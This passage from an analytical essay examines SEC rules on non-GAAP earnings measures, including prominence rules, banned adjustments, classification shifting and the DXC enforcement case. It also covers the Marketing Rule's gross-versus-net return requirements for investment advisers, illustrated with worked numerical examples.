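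These results fit Elliott's, but they cannot show that where adjusted earnings appeared caused the stronger response. Managers may put adjusted earnings in the headline in the quarters when the figure is most informative, and investors would then respond more strongly wherever it appeared.

In *Disclosure Prominence and the Quality of Non-GAAP Earnings*, Chen, Gee and Neilson (2019) found evidence for this more favorable explanation. They studied companies that reported non-GAAP earnings per share between 2003 and 2016. A large proportion put that figure ahead of the GAAP one despite the rule. On average, companies that gave the non-GAAP figure prominence reported higher-quality non-GAAP earnings. The same pattern held in settings where no rule governed prominence, so fear of the SEC does not explain it. Investors seemed to ignore prominence when quality was low. A minority of companies did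 use prominence to mislead, and these showed signs of weaker monitoring by investors.

Bowen and colleagues found that companies emphasize the more flattering figure, and Chen and colleagues found that they emphasize the more informative one. Both findings can be true because these are often the same figure. Leaving out a large one-time charge, for example, can make earnings both higher and a better guide to next year. Bowen and colleagues read the shifts in emphasis within each company as a sign that managers pick the flattering figure. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the most informative measure stays the same from quarter to quarter, but a one-time charge can change which measure is most informative.

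If most companies emphasize a figure because it is informative, the prominence duty makes honest companies lead with a less useful number to restrain the minority with other motives. This does little harm as long as the duty only changes the order, because the adjusted figure can follow in the same line.

### Banning the full adjusted income statement

One part of interpretation 102.10 goes beyond order and removes information. The staff object to any non-GAAP income statement, which they define as one made up of non-GAAP measures that includes all or most of the lines and subtotals in a GAAP income statement. The software company would produce one if it extended its reconciliation like this:

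| $ million | GAAP | Adjustments | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Cost of revenue | –120 | +15 | –105 |
| Research and development | –140 | +25 | –115 |
| Sales and administration | –145 | +25 | –120 |
| Restructuring | –15 | +15 | 0 |
| Operating result | –20 | +80 | 60 |
| Tax | 0 | –10 | –10 |
| **Net result** | **–20** | **+70** | **50** |

The right-hand column looks like a complete set of accounts under another standard, but the company made up that standard. Nearly every line in the column is also a separate non-GAAP measure. Deloitte gives these as the staff's reasons and suggests that a company choose the few adjusted measures investors need, then reconcile and explain each one separately.

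But investors who want to know what the company really spends on research can see from the table that $25 million of the $140 million is an adjustment. The shorter reconciliation did not show this.

*Securities and Exchange Commission Regulation and Non-GAAP Income Statements* (Gomez, Heflin and Wang, 2023) studies companies that stopped publishing these statements after the SEC told them to. It compares the change at these companies with the change over the same period at unaffected companies (a difference-in-differences design). After the statements disappeared, earnings announcements and the adjusted earnings in them became less informative. Analysts' forecasts became less accurate and differed more from one another. Information asymmetry, the gap between what better- and worse-informed investors know, increased.

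The SEC does not pick companies at random, so forecasts for those it wrote to might have worsened even without a letter. But companies also became more likely to drop their statements after an industry peer received a letter. If any of these companies were in the comparison group, the study would have understated the harm.

The companies that published full adjusted statements tended to be complex, with many analysts and large institutional shareholders. Their readers were therefore unlike the nonprofessionals in Elliott's experiment, and the ban may have protected few people while depriving many analysts of detail they used. Black and Christensen argue in *Policy implications of research on non-GAAP reporting* that the staff's interpretations may have gone too far in restricting some disclosures, and favor slightly looser enforcement. One compromise would be to preserve the detail by allowing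 the three-column table as long as it came after the ordinary GAAP income statement.

### Whether anyone can check "equal" mechanically

Two numbers in a text cannot have equal positions, because one has to come first. The staff resolved this by always putting GAAP first, which also made a vague standard easy to check. Parrino cites a review of S&P 500 earnings releases in which the share of companies presenting GAAP measures more prominently rose from 52% in the quarter before the 2016 guidance to 81% in the quarter after it. The rise was so large and quick that the list probably caused much of it, although the staff were also writing to companies about prominence at the time.

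The earlier decline in emphasis on pro forma earnings is harder to attribute to the prominence duty. In Bowen and colleagues' sample, pro forma earnings came first in 81% of releases in 2001 and 49% in 2002, before the duty took effect. The SEC's warning and the accounting scandals came in between. The sample also consisted of companies that were publishing pro forma earnings in early 2001, and some of them later stopped. Releases that still included the figure showed a smaller shift in emphasis toward GAAP.

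A computer program could check much of the list. It could confirm that each adjusted figure comes after the matching GAAP figure, in the same size and weight of type, that the reconciliation starts with GAAP, and that every chart of adjusted figures has a GAAP counterpart. It would be harder to automate judgments about whether two discussions are "similar" or whether a table has "most" of the lines of an income statement. Adjectives would also be hard to check, because "exceptional" has no obvious equivalent for a loss.

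A release could also pass all the mechanical checks and still favor the adjusted numbers. The software company could print two charts of the same size but stretch the vertical scale of the adjusted one, so that a rise from $40 million to $50 million looked like a surge. A company could also report more adjusted figures than GAAP ones. ADT's net loss was the comparable GAAP figure for both its adjusted EBITDA and its adjusted net income, so it could have stated the loss once and followed it with increases in both adjusted measures. Deloitte's advice to consider volume would apply here, but there is no set ratio of adjusted to GAAP figures.

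Parrino points out that the staff look at individual references to each measure, and that it is unclear whether a company could defend one badly placed figure by showing that the release as a whole is fair. Checking each reference takes less work and is more predictable than judging the whole release, but it will also flag some releases that mislead nobody.

In most cases, Item 10(e) does not apply to speech. When a company gives figures in speeches, calls or broadcasts, a note to Rule 100 of Regulation G lets it put the GAAP comparison and reconciliation on its website if it gives the web address in the same presentation. An executive can therefore spend ten minutes of an earnings call on adjusted earnings and refer listeners to the website for the GAAP loss. Bowen and colleagues expected the emphasis on these calls to resemble that in the written releases, but they did not check because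 collecting the transcripts would have cost too much.

Equal prominence is even harder to judge in video, because a speaker can discuss one number while another appears in a caption. A rule could be based on how long each figure is on screen and how long the speaker discusses it, but a viewer may remember what the speaker said and ignore the caption.

A one-line post on social media is also outside Item 10(e) unless the company includes it in a filing or a covered earnings release. Such a post could easily give the loss equal prominence, since the compliant headline for the software company has fewer than 80 characters. The reconciliation would not fit, so readers would have to follow a link to find out why the two figures are $70 million apart.

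## Banned adjustments and the ways around them

A company that reconciles its adjusted figure and puts the GAAP figure first still has wide freedom over what to adjust. freewritings.law's *Understanding the Requirements Related to the Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* lists the few practices that Item 10(e) bans in SEC filings. Companies may not put non-GAAP measures in their GAAP financial statements or the notes to them, whereas the international standard IFRS 18 brings some such measures into the audited notes. They also may not give non-GAAP measures titles that readers could confuse with GAAP ones, or leave costs payable in cash out of most liquidity measures. Item 10(e) also sets a two-year test for charges and gains that a company calls non-recurring.

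For every other adjustment, a company has to work out what the general ban in Rule 100(b) forbids. The SEC staff explain their reading of it in interpretations 100.01 to 100.06.

### Adjustments that the staff may treat as misleading

Suppose the software company pays $12 million a year to rent the servers that run its product. If it added this back, its adjusted earnings would rise from $50 million to $62 million (ignoring tax, as in the examples below). The reconciliation would be correct, but the company couldn't operate without servers. In Interpretation 100.01, the staff warn against excluding "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses". They treat an operating expense as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals. To decide whether it is normal, they consider the company's operations, strategy, industry and regulation. A retailer that opens twenty shops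 a year would struggle to justify excluding the cost of opening them, but a manufacturer building its first new factory in decades would have a better case.

The staff's example covers only cash expenses. It therefore leaves out stock pay and amortization, which recur every quarter but use no cash, although the staff do not say that excluding them is always acceptable. Ashby and colleagues found that the largest exclusions in 2013–2023 were write-downs of goodwill and other assets, stock pay, amortization and restructuring. Of these, only restructuring usually involves much cash. In the decade before, the largest exclusions had included more irregular items, such as legal settlements and the cost of retiring debt early. Much of the growth in recurring exclusions has therefore been in costs that the staff's example does not cover.

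Interpretation 100.02 covers changes in how a company calculates a measure from one period to the next. Suppose the software company paid $5 million to settle lawsuits in each of the last two years. It deducted the cost from its adjusted earnings in the first year, reporting $40 million, but not in the second, reporting $50 million. That looks like growth of 25%. Earnings would have grown from $40 million to $45 million, or 12.5%, if it had deducted the settlements in both years, and from $45 million to $50 million, or 11%, if it had deducted them in neither. The staff expect the company to disclose and explain the change. If the change is significant, the company may also have to recalculate the earlier figure.

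Under interpretation 100.03, a company could break the rule by removing non-recurring charges while keeping non-recurring gains from the same period. Trump Hotels did this in 1999. The SEC staff issued the current wording in May 2016, more than 14 years after the SEC's order in the Trump Hotels case.

A company can also replace an accounting principle with its own. Suppose the software company sells a three-year subscription and bills the customer $90 million at the start. GAAP spreads the revenue at $30 million a year. If the company reports "adjusted revenue" of $90 million in the first year, it has changed when revenue counts as earned. The staff call such measures "individually tailored" in interpretation 100.04 and may consider them misleading. Their other examples include switching from accrual accounting, which records costs when the company incurs them, to recording costs when it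 pays them, and changing whether the company reports revenue as a seller or as an agent. If a website sells a $100 hotel room and keeps $15, GAAP may require it to report $100 as the seller or $15 as the hotel's agent, and an adjusted measure should not swap one for the other.

Finally, interpretation 100.05 deals with labels. The software company has revenue of $400 million and spends $120 million providing its service. If it called the remaining $280 million "net revenue", readers might mistake a measure of profit for a measure of sales. The interpretation also covers failing to identify a measure as non-GAAP, and using a GAAP name such as "gross profit" for a figure the company calculates differently.

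The staff are firmer about labels than about the other practices. They write that their examples of bad labels "would violate" Rule 100(b), but that the others "could" or "may" mislead. A bad label is also the easiest problem to fix, because the company can correct it and keep the number.

### Whether full disclosure can cure a misleading measure

In December 2022 the SEC staff added interpretation 100.06, under which a measure can be so misleading that even extensive, detailed disclosure of every adjustment would not fix it. The SEC was more lenient at first. According to Kolev, Marquardt and McVay in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, its 2001 warning stated that it would not consider a figure misleading if the company disclosed in plain English how the figure departed from GAAP and by how much.

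One argument for the stricter view is that numbers get repeated without their explanations. The software company's $90 million of adjusted revenue could appear in a news alert or a table comparing it with competitors, and few readers would look up the $60 million adjustment. Readers who see the disclosure may still give the headline figure too much weight, as Elliott's nonprofessional investors did, apparently without noticing. And if disclosure were always enough, a company could use any formula it liked as long as it showed the calculation.

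The main argument against the ban is that a fully disclosed measure adds information without removing any. Readers who reject the $60 million adjustment can reverse it to get the GAAP figure, and those who want to know how much the company has billed learn something that GAAP revenue doesn't show. Removing disclosures can also do harm: Gomez and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts got worse when companies dropped their full non-GAAP income statements.

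Interpretation 100.06 also gives no example and no test. If the staff object on this ground, a company can't satisfy them with another footnote, so it has to argue or drop the measure. A cautious company might drop a useful measure before anyone objects. On average, adjusted earnings still predict later results much better than the excluded amounts do, but we can infer little from this average about the extreme measures the staff have in mind.

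The stricter view is easier to defend for tailored accounting than for ordinary add-backs. A reader who dislikes the exclusion of restructuring costs only has to put one cost back. Changing when a company counts revenue also affects its growth rate, its profit margin and every comparison with a competitor, in that year and later ones. In the second year of the $90 million contract, adjusted revenue from it would be zero even though the company was still providing the service. To undo the change, a reader would need the adjustment for every period.

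### The gap in the two-year test

Item 10(e) appears to stop companies from excluding recurring costs. Under its two-year test, a company may not adjust a performance measure to eliminate or smooth an item it identifies as non-recurring, infrequent or unusual if a similar charge or gain occurred within the past two years or is reasonably likely to recur within the next two.

Under interpretation 102.03, however, the ban depends on how the company describes the item. The software company, which spends about $15 million on restructuring every year, cannot call that cost "non-recurring". But it can list the cost as "restructuring" instead and still add back the full $15 million, so its adjusted earnings stay at $50 million.

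The test still has some value because it stops the company from making a false claim about next year. Without it, an investor might reasonably expect the $15 million to disappear. The photography company Eastman Kodak reported "nonrecurring" losses in 10 of 12 years, according to a 2002 article cited in *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting* (McVay, 2006). The test would have prevented Kodak from using that word for any charge that closely followed a similar one, but Kodak could still have excluded the charge.

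Companies may not publish liquidity measures per share, because readers could mistake them for earnings per share. If a company presents such a measure as a performance measure to avoid this ban, the staff disregard that label and examine what the number measures. They could have read the two-year test in the same way. Instead, interpretation 102.03 refers companies to 100.01, so the general ban has to cover recurring costs that pass the two-year test.

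The same cost can be non-recurring under Item 10(e) and recurring under 100.01. Suppose a company closes some of its offices every three years. Item 10(e) allows it to call the cost non-recurring because no similar charge falls within two years before or after. Under 100.01, the staff would regard this operating expense as recurring, and they could object to its exclusion if they also considered it a normal part of running the business.

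### Moving ordinary costs into special items

Companies can also keep to the permitted adjustments but change what goes into them. In classification shifting, a company moves ordinary operating expenses into special items, which are costs or gains it presents as unusual or infrequent, such as the cost of a restructuring or merger. The shift leaves GAAP net income unchanged.

Suppose the software company moves $10 million of its programmers' ordinary salaries out of research and development and into restructuring:

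| $ million | Correct | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | –140 | –130 |
| Restructuring | –15 | –25 |
| GAAP net loss | –20 | –20 |
| Restructuring added back | +15 | +25 |
| **Adjusted earnings** | **50** | **60** |

The reconciliation still adds up, and it starts from a correct GAAP loss. To find the problem, a reader would need to know which salaries the company had counted as restructuring costs.

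McVay explains why moving a cost to another line appeals to managers. It doesn't reduce next year's profit, as bringing forward next year's sales would. Auditors may look less closely because the total is right, and an invoice or payroll record may not show whether a cost belonged to a restructuring. But the misclassification still violates GAAP. The SEC determined, for example, that the company Borden had put $192 million of marketing expenses into a restructuring charge.

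To estimate how common the practice was, McVay studied 76,901 company-years from 1989 to 2003. She predicted each company's core earnings, meaning sales minus the cost of goods sold and selling, general and administrative expenses. She based the prediction on the company's earlier results, other financial data and what was normal for its industry that year. Then she compared actual core earnings with the prediction in years when the company had special items. Better-than-expected earnings could mean that the company had moved costs out of its core expenses. They could also mean that a restructuring had made it more efficient, but that improvement should last, whereas moved costs should reappear the following year.

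For each dollar of special items, core earnings were 2.2 cents higher than predicted, and about 1 cent of this disappeared the next year. McVay therefore estimates that about 2.2% of special items were actually ordinary expenses. The estimate is 16.2% for highly valued growth companies that matched analysts' forecasts or beat them by one cent. The misclassified expenses average only $287,000 per company-year over the whole sample. For companies whose special items were at least 5% of sales, they average $1.66 million, or almost three cents per share, which can decide whether a company meets a forecast.

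McVay also read the accounts for 190 company-years at large companies with big special items. Core earnings were unexpectedly high, and later fell back, only when the special items were of a kind that could hide ordinary costs, such as restructuring charges. The pattern did not appear with write-downs of buildings or goodwill, where it is hard to hide salaries or legal fees. These cases are better evidence than the full sample, because the full-sample result reversed under three other ways of controlling for accruals, the part of earnings that the company has not yet received or paid in cash. The pattern in the 190 cases was weaker under those controls but still present.

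Later researchers have tried to fix this weakness. Abdalla and Clubb, in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*, note research suggesting that the accruals control biases the standard model, and propose a better one. Nagar and Sen (2016), in *Classification Shifting*, used a revised model and found that the practice continued in 2001–2010 and had grown. The 2.2% is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

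Regulation G may have made it more attractive to shift ordinary expenses into charges such as restructuring. A reconciliation reveals that a company has excluded ordinary salaries if they are labeled as salaries, but not if they are included in a restructuring charge. In *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, Kolev, Marquardt and McVay tested this on 104,954 company-quarters from 1998 to 2004, comparing those before and after mid-2001. They took adjusted earnings from the I/B/E/S database rather than from the companies' own releases.

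Exclusions improved overall after mid-2001. Each dollar of excluded costs then preceded 24 cents of further costs over the next four quarters, down from 55 cents before. The 28 companies that had regularly excluded costs and then stopped included some of the worst offenders. Each dollar they excluded had preceded $1.71 of further costs, compared with 41 cents at other companies.

The picture changed when the researchers separated special items from all other exclusions. The figures below show the operating income that followed each dollar of excluded costs:

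| Type of exclusion | Before mid-2001 | After mid-2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Special items | +$0.56 | +$0.27 |
| Other exclusions | –$1.73 | –$1.07 |

The figure for other exclusions moved closer to zero, as expected if companies were excluding fewer recurring costs. The figure for special items fell from 56 to 27 cents. Positive figures may reflect real benefits, since closing a loss-making division can raise later profits, but the fall suggests that companies had begun to include more recurring costs among special items. With a different set of control variables, the figure for special items went from a gain of 3 cents to a loss of 20 cents.

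Among companies with nearly complete records, the overall improvement was no longer statistically significant. The improvement in other exclusions and the decline in special items both remained, which is consistent with companies having moved some costs from one category to the other. But the two periods compared had very different economic conditions, and a recession can also change what special items predict about later profits.

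### DXC Technology

A company can end up excluding recurring costs from its adjusted earnings even if nobody planned to. The information technology company DXC was formed in April 2017, when Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) merged with most of a Hewlett Packard Enterprise services business. Its adjusted earnings excluded "transaction, separation and integration-related" (TSI) costs. DXC described these as costs related to integration planning, financing and advisory fees for the merger and other acquisitions, and the cost of separating its US public sector business.

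DXC also excluded more than $38 million over six consecutive quarters for moving a data center, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of DXC Technology Company* (2023). CSC's landlord had announced before the merger that it would not renew the lease, so the company would have had to move anyway. Other exclusions included the fees of consultants who looked for unclaimed research tax credits going back to 2015, some of DXC's audit fees, the cost of adopting a new accounting standard for leases, and part of a settlement with a former executive it had fired.

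DXC's business units proposed which costs to classify as TSI and had a reason to propose many, because each approved cost disappeared from the unit's internal profit-and-loss figures. A financial planning group approved the proposals without requiring written justification. Some of its employees thought the controller's group would decide what belonged in the public figures, while the controller's group thought the planners had already checked. At the end of each quarter, the controller's group received a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of lines and no project descriptions, and had little time to review it. DXC had circulated several drafts of a policy on non-GAAP measures but adopted none.

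An assistant controller repeatedly objected. In one quarter, they questioned $19 million of internal labor and asked for a breakdown by project. They did not receive one, and DXC published the figures anyway.

The SEC found that DXC had overstated its adjusted net income in three quarters by at least $29 million, $30 million and $24 million, or about 5% of each reported total ($573 million, $589 million and $472 million). DXC agreed to pay $8 million and to adopt proper policies and controls, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2023). The SEC found negligence, which did not require it to show that anyone meant to mislead investors.

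The SEC found a breach of Rule 100(b) by comparing the costs DXC had excluded with DXC's own description of them. It didn't have to decide which costs are normal for a technology company. A company's definition can therefore work as a precise rule for that company, which makes a violation easier to prove but also rewards vague drafting. If DXC had described its adjustment as "costs of mergers, relocations and other corporate projects", the cost of moving its data center would have matched the description. The SEC would then have had to make the harder argument that the move was a normal operating expense.

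### Customer counts and other operating metrics

A company that finds the rules on adjusted earnings too strict can draw attention instead to operating metrics such as subscriber counts, which fall outside the definition of a non-GAAP measure. GAAP has no standard way of counting customers, so a company that publishes a customer count has no GAAP figure to show beside it or reconcile it to.

Say the software company has 10,000 customers and $400 million of revenue, or $40,000 per customer. It stops counting 2,000 customers who still pay but haven't logged in for a year. Revenue per customer rises 25% to $50,000, although the business hasn't changed. This ratio isn't a non-GAAP measure either. The narrower definition also reduces the number of customers by 20%, so the company could improve both figures only by using one definition for the count and another for the ratio.

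Rule 100(b) applies only to non-GAAP measures, so the main protection against misleading customer counts is the ordinary law against fraud. In January 2020 the SEC added guidance on metrics that companies use when they discuss their results. It calls on companies to define each metric clearly and explain how they calculate it, why it is useful to investors and how management uses it. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing the change, the reasons for it and its effects. A software company that reported 2,000 fewer customers because it changed its method would therefore have to consider explaining the drop. But the guidance does not define "customer", so two competitors could both follow it and publish counts that investors can't compare.

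### Gaps and repairs since 2003

The SEC and its staff have revised their position several times, usually after companies had found room in the previous version:

| Year | Change | Problem addressed | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Regulation G and Item 10(e) | Adjusted figures with no GAAP comparison | Recurring costs under other names |
| 2010 | New staff interpretations | Uncertainty about how the staff would apply the rules | More freedom to exclude recurring costs |
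| 2016 | Four new interpretations and eight updated ones | Less prominent GAAP figures, changes of method, one-sided exclusions | What counts as a normal, recurring cost |
| 2022 | 100.05 and 100.06 added; 100.01, 100.04 and the prominence list expanded or clarified | Irregular but repeated costs, tailored accounting, misleading labels | Recurring costs that use no cash; operating metrics |

The 2010 revision went in the opposite direction from the others, and Ashby and colleagues report that many saw it as a relaxation. Interpretation 102.04, issued that January and still in force, allows a company to publish a non-GAAP measure even if its managers don't use it to run the business. Managers can therefore design a measure purely for investors.

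The growth in adjusted earnings began several years before the looser interpretations, though they may have encouraged it. By 2016 the SEC's chair was complaining that some companies took their measures "too far", and the staff tightened the interpretations that May.

Companies and the staff still disagree about what the rules allow, despite the revisions. According to freewritings.law, non-GAAP measures have been among the three most common subjects of the staff's letters to companies in almost every year since 2013, and were the most common in the year to June 2025. Some of these letters may reflect closer scrutiny rather than worse behavior.

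### Precise rules and a general standard

A precise rule is easier to evade than a general ban. A company can get around the two-year test by deleting an adjective such as "non-recurring", or by waiting 25 months between similar charges. Neither would be a reliable defense under the general ban, because the SEC staff consider what a cost is and how it relates to the business. A general ban can also cover tricks that nobody had thought of when the SEC wrote it. It could have covered one-sided exclusions from the first day of Regulation G, long before interpretation 100.03 took its current form.

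A general standard is harder to obey. The software company can quickly check whether it had a restructuring charge in the past two years and remove the word "non-recurring" if it did. It can't be nearly as sure whether the staff will consider that restructuring a normal expense. Its lawyers can study the staff's letters to other companies, but the answer depends on each company's circumstances. This uncertainty may hurt careful companies most, because they give up useful adjustments to be safe, while bolder ones publish and wait for an objection.

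Even the two-year test leaves room for argument, which narrows the difference. The record shows whether a charge occurred last year, but someone must judge whether it was "similar" to this year's or is "reasonably likely" to recur, and management knows more about its plans than the staff do. Interpretations also narrow the difference by making the general ban more precise over time. Once the staff had stated that irregular costs could be recurring, a company could no longer defend an adjustment by saying the cost was irregular, but it also knew better what to avoid.

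Another way to limit discretion is to fix the definition of the adjusted measure. Real estate companies often report funds from operations, a measure defined by their trade association, the National Association of Real Estate Investment Trusts. The SEC staff accept the definition in effect in May 2016 and do not object if companies present the figure per share. Investors can then compare two property companies without first undoing each one's own adjustments. But under interpretation 102.02, a property company may also publish an adjusted version of funds from operations, subject to the usual rules. Ashby and colleagues note that the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes GAAP, is considering whether to define some other non-GAAP measures.

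## Returns before and after fees

An investment adviser's own fee is the cost it has most reason to leave out of an advertised return. Paragraph (d)(1) of the Marketing Rule therefore forbids advertisements that show gross performance without net performance. The two figures must cover the same period and use the same type of return and the same method. The net figure must be at least as prominent as the gross one, in a format that makes them easy to compare. SEC staff quote this text in *Marketing Compliance* (2026), a page of answers to questions about the rule.

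The requirement grew out of an older SEC staff position. The SEC's *Association for Investment Management and Research* (1996) describes a 1986 letter to Clover Capital Management in which the staff objected to advertised results that did not deduct advisory fees, brokerage commissions and other client expenses. The law firm Proskauer notes that the Marketing Rule codified the staff's long-held view that gross performance may appear only alongside net.

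Net performance therefore has the same role as GAAP earnings. An adviser may publish it alone, but may not publish gross performance without it. Unlike a company, the adviser does not have to reconcile the two figures. The SEC proposed requiring a schedule of fees but dropped the requirement from the final rule. A reader can see, for example, that costs reduced returns by two percentage points a year, but not how much of that went to the manager rather than the fund's lawyers and accountants.

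If fees reduce a fund's yearly return from 8% to 6%, $100,000 grows to about $179,100 after ten years instead of $215,900. The investor's profit is $79,100 instead of $115,900, nearly a third less. A yearly fee of 2% of the original $100,000 would total only $20,000 over the ten years. The investor loses $36,800 because the fee grows with the account and money paid in fees stops earning returns. After 30 years, the account would hold about $574,000 instead of $1,006,000.

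Fees can also reverse the ranking of advisers. An adviser who earns 9% and charges 3.5 percentage points leaves clients with less than one who earns 8% and charges 1 point.

### Sales charges in mutual fund returns

The standard return that mutual funds advertise falls outside the Marketing Rule, but it is already net of the fund's expenses. A fund pays its manager and running costs out of its own assets, which lowers the value of every share, and the return is calculated from share values.

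A sales charge doesn't affect the share value, because the investor pays it separately when buying or selling. The SEC's standard formula brings it in:

P × (1 + T)ⁿ = ERV

P is a hypothetical first payment of $1,000, ERV is the amount the investor would get by cashing in after n years, and T is the average annual return. The formula deducts the maximum sales charge from the first payment and any exit charge from the final amount. The SEC's *Disclosure of Mutual Fund After-Tax Returns* (2001) explains that this makes figures comparable between funds that charge investors when they buy and funds that charge them when they sell.

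Suppose a fund earns 8% a year after expenses and charges investors a one-time 5% fee when they buy. If an investor pays $1,000, $950 reaches the fund. After one year the investor has $1,026, a return of 2.6%. After ten years the investor has about $2,051, or 7.4% a year. The fee reduces the annual return far more for someone who sells early, and a single figure for all holding periods would hide that difference.

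### How a loan can raise the return and lower the profit

Investors in a private fund usually promise a sum at the start and pay it in stages, when the manager asks for it. Their return depends on when they pay as well as how much, so private funds often report an internal rate of return (IRR), the annual discount rate at which payments into the fund and payments out of it have the same present value.

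Suppose a fund buys an asset for 100 and sells it for 150 after three years. If investors pay the 100 at the start, the IRR is 14.5%, because 100 growing at 14.5% a year for three years becomes 150. Suppose instead that the fund borrows the 100 for the first year through a subscription line of credit, which is a loan backed by the money investors have promised but not yet paid. After a year, investors pay 105 to cover the loan and 5 of interest. They receive 150 two years later, so their IRR rises to 19.5%, even though the asset performed the same and their profit fell from 50 to 45.

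The Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), which represents investors in private funds, gives a longer example in *Subscription Lines of Credit and Alignment of Interests* (2017). A fund buys an asset for 100, pays 2 a year in management fees and sells it for 162 after six years. Borrowing costs 4 a year.

| | No loan | One-year loan | Two-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors pay in | 112 | 116 | 120 |
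| Investors receive | 162 | 162 | 162 |
| Profit | 50 | 46 | 42 |
| Multiple | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| IRR | 6.62% | 7.14% | 7.98% |

The multiple is the amount investors receive divided by the amount they pay in. It reflects the cost of the loan but not the time taken, so a multiple of 1.45 could have taken six years or sixteen.

The higher IRR can come with a real gain for investors. In the three-year example, an investor who earned 8% on the 100 during the first year would gain 8 and pay only 5 for the delay. But investors have to keep the money ready for the manager's call, which limits what they can earn on it, and the IRR doesn't include those earnings. Some investors want the delay. A fund finance chief quoted in Private Funds CFO's *CFOs push back on two IRRs, but embrace credit line transparency* said that plenty of investors and their advisers ask for longer loans, and added, "That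 pressure is not coming from us."

Managers can have their own reason to borrow. Suppose a manager receives a share of the profit only if investors earn at least 8% a year, counted from the day they pay in their money. If the asset in the three-year example sold for 125, the IRR would be 7.7% without the loan and 9.1% with it. The manager would therefore receive a share of the profit only by borrowing, even though the loan would reduce that profit from 25 to 20.

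Fees add another opportunity to mislead. Go back to the sale at 150, and suppose the manager deducts a fee of 6 from the proceeds:

| | Gross IRR | Net IRR |
|---|---|---|
| Without the loan | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| With the loan | 19.5% | 17.1% |

An adviser could advertise a gross IRR of 14.5% and a net IRR of 17.1% if the gross figure ignored a loan to the fund and the net figure reflected it. Both would be correct, but the fee would appear to have raised the return. In February 2024 the SEC staff said that an adviser may not show a gross IRR that ignores such a loan with only a net IRR that reflects it. The two figures start on different dates and use different methods, and showing them together doesn't help readers compare them.

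Matching the two figures is not enough, because the loan raises both the 19.5% and the 17.1%. The staff also consider an adviser in breach of the general prohibitions if it shows only a net IRR that reflects the loan, without adding either a comparable figure, such as the 12.9%, or appropriate disclosures about the loan's effect. An adviser that chooses disclosures might therefore tell readers that borrowing raised the IRR but not that it added more than four percentage points.

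Investors had already asked for both numbers in ILPA's *Enhancing Transparency Around Subscription Lines of Credit* (2020), which recommends that managers report returns with and without the loan. Reed Smith's *ILPA guidance on subscription line transparency* (2020) lists what else investors should receive each quarter, including the credit line's size and balance and the average number of days each drawing remains outstanding. This guidance covers reports to existing investors, whereas the Marketing Rule protects prospective ones.

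### Net returns for a single investment

Fees are easier to deduct from a whole fund's return than from the return on one of its investments. Before the Marketing Rule, many advisers gave gross and net returns for the whole fund but only a gross return for each investment, according to the law firm Debevoise (2025). The rule also requires net figures for extracted performance, defined as "the performance results of a subset of investments extracted from a portfolio". Because the definition uses the plural "investments", advisers were unsure whether it covered a single investment.

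On January 11, 2023, two months after the compliance date, the SEC staff answered that it did. They reasoned that advisers could otherwise use hindsight to pick their profitable investments. McDermott's *The SEC’s Staff Issues a New Marketing Rule FAQ on Net Performance* (2023) objects that the staff did not explain how deducting fees would solve this problem. Suppose a fund with twenty investments advertises only its best one, which returned 40% a year. A reader who sees 38% instead still learns nothing about the other nineteen. The whole fund's return is much more useful for judging them, and the rule already banned unfair selection.

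The staff had also required a number without explaining how to calculate it. A fund usually pays fees on its whole portfolio, so somebody has to decide how much belongs to each investment. The CFA Institute and Investment Adviser Association's *Survey Report on SEC Marketing Rule Compliance Practices* (2024) describes two common methods. If the fund returned 10% before fees and 8% after, the "spread" method subtracts two percentage points from each investment's gross return. The "ratio" method multiplies each gross return by 8/10. Applied to investments with different results, they give:

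| Investment's gross IRR | Net IRR, spread method | Net IRR, ratio method |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 32% |
| 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 1% | –1% | 0.8% |
| –10% | –12% | –8% |

The methods agree only when an investment performs exactly like the fund. For the losing investment, applying the ratio method mechanically makes the result look better after fees than before. Only about a quarter of the 189 firms surveyed calculated net IRRs for single investments. Of these, 53% used the spread method, 12% the ratio method and 35% something else. The percentages are rough because so few firms made the calculation, and CFA Institute and the Investment Adviser Association suspect that the ratio method is more common than the percentages indicate.

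Fees that depend on profit make the problem worse. If a fund buys two assets for 100 each, gains 60 on one and loses 60 on the other, its overall profit is zero, and a manager entitled to 20% of that profit receives nothing. The successful investment's net gain could be 60, because investors paid no profit share, or 48, if 20% is deducted anyway. Akin Gump's *SEC Staff Extends ‘Net’ Performance Presentation Requirement to Case Studies* (2023) lists many more decisions, such as the order in which to assume the fund sells its assets and whether to allow for the manager having to repay some of its share later.

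Debevoise describes the industry's view that a net return for part of a fund is at best not useful and at worst misleading, because it depends on a hypothetical allocation of costs. This is a good objection to the 2023 answer, but it should not rule out every allocated figure. Amortization also allocates costs by convention, and it still makes companies' accounts more useful. The 2023 answer was flawed because it let each adviser choose its own convention. If the staff had prescribed the spread method, the results would have been somewhat arbitrary but comparable.

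Advisers had similar trouble deciding which other statistics counted as performance. One example is contribution to return, the part of a portfolio's return that came from a particular holding or group of holdings. If technology shares make up 30% of a portfolio and return 20%, they contribute six percentage points. Of the firms in the 2024 survey that published this statistic, 48% treated it as performance that needed a net version and 45% did not. About half of all the firms left it out of their marketing, and many commented that they had removed such statistics because of the rule. Some had never published them, so the rule did not cause every omission. But the comments suggest that investors lost some useful detail because of the rule, as they did when the SEC objected to full adjusted income statements.

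### The 2025 relief

On March 19, 2025, the staff replaced their 2023 answer. They would no longer recommend enforcement action over a gross-only return for one or more investments if the adviser met four conditions. The advertisement has to identify the return as gross and accompany it with the whole portfolio's gross and net returns. These must be at least as prominent as the extract and easy to compare with it. They must also cover a period that includes the whole period of the extract. A private fund could write:

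> **Whole fund, 2018–2024: 10% a year before fees, 8% after fees**
>
> **Investment in Company A, 2020–2023: 40% a year before fees (see the fund's returns above for the overall effect of fees)**

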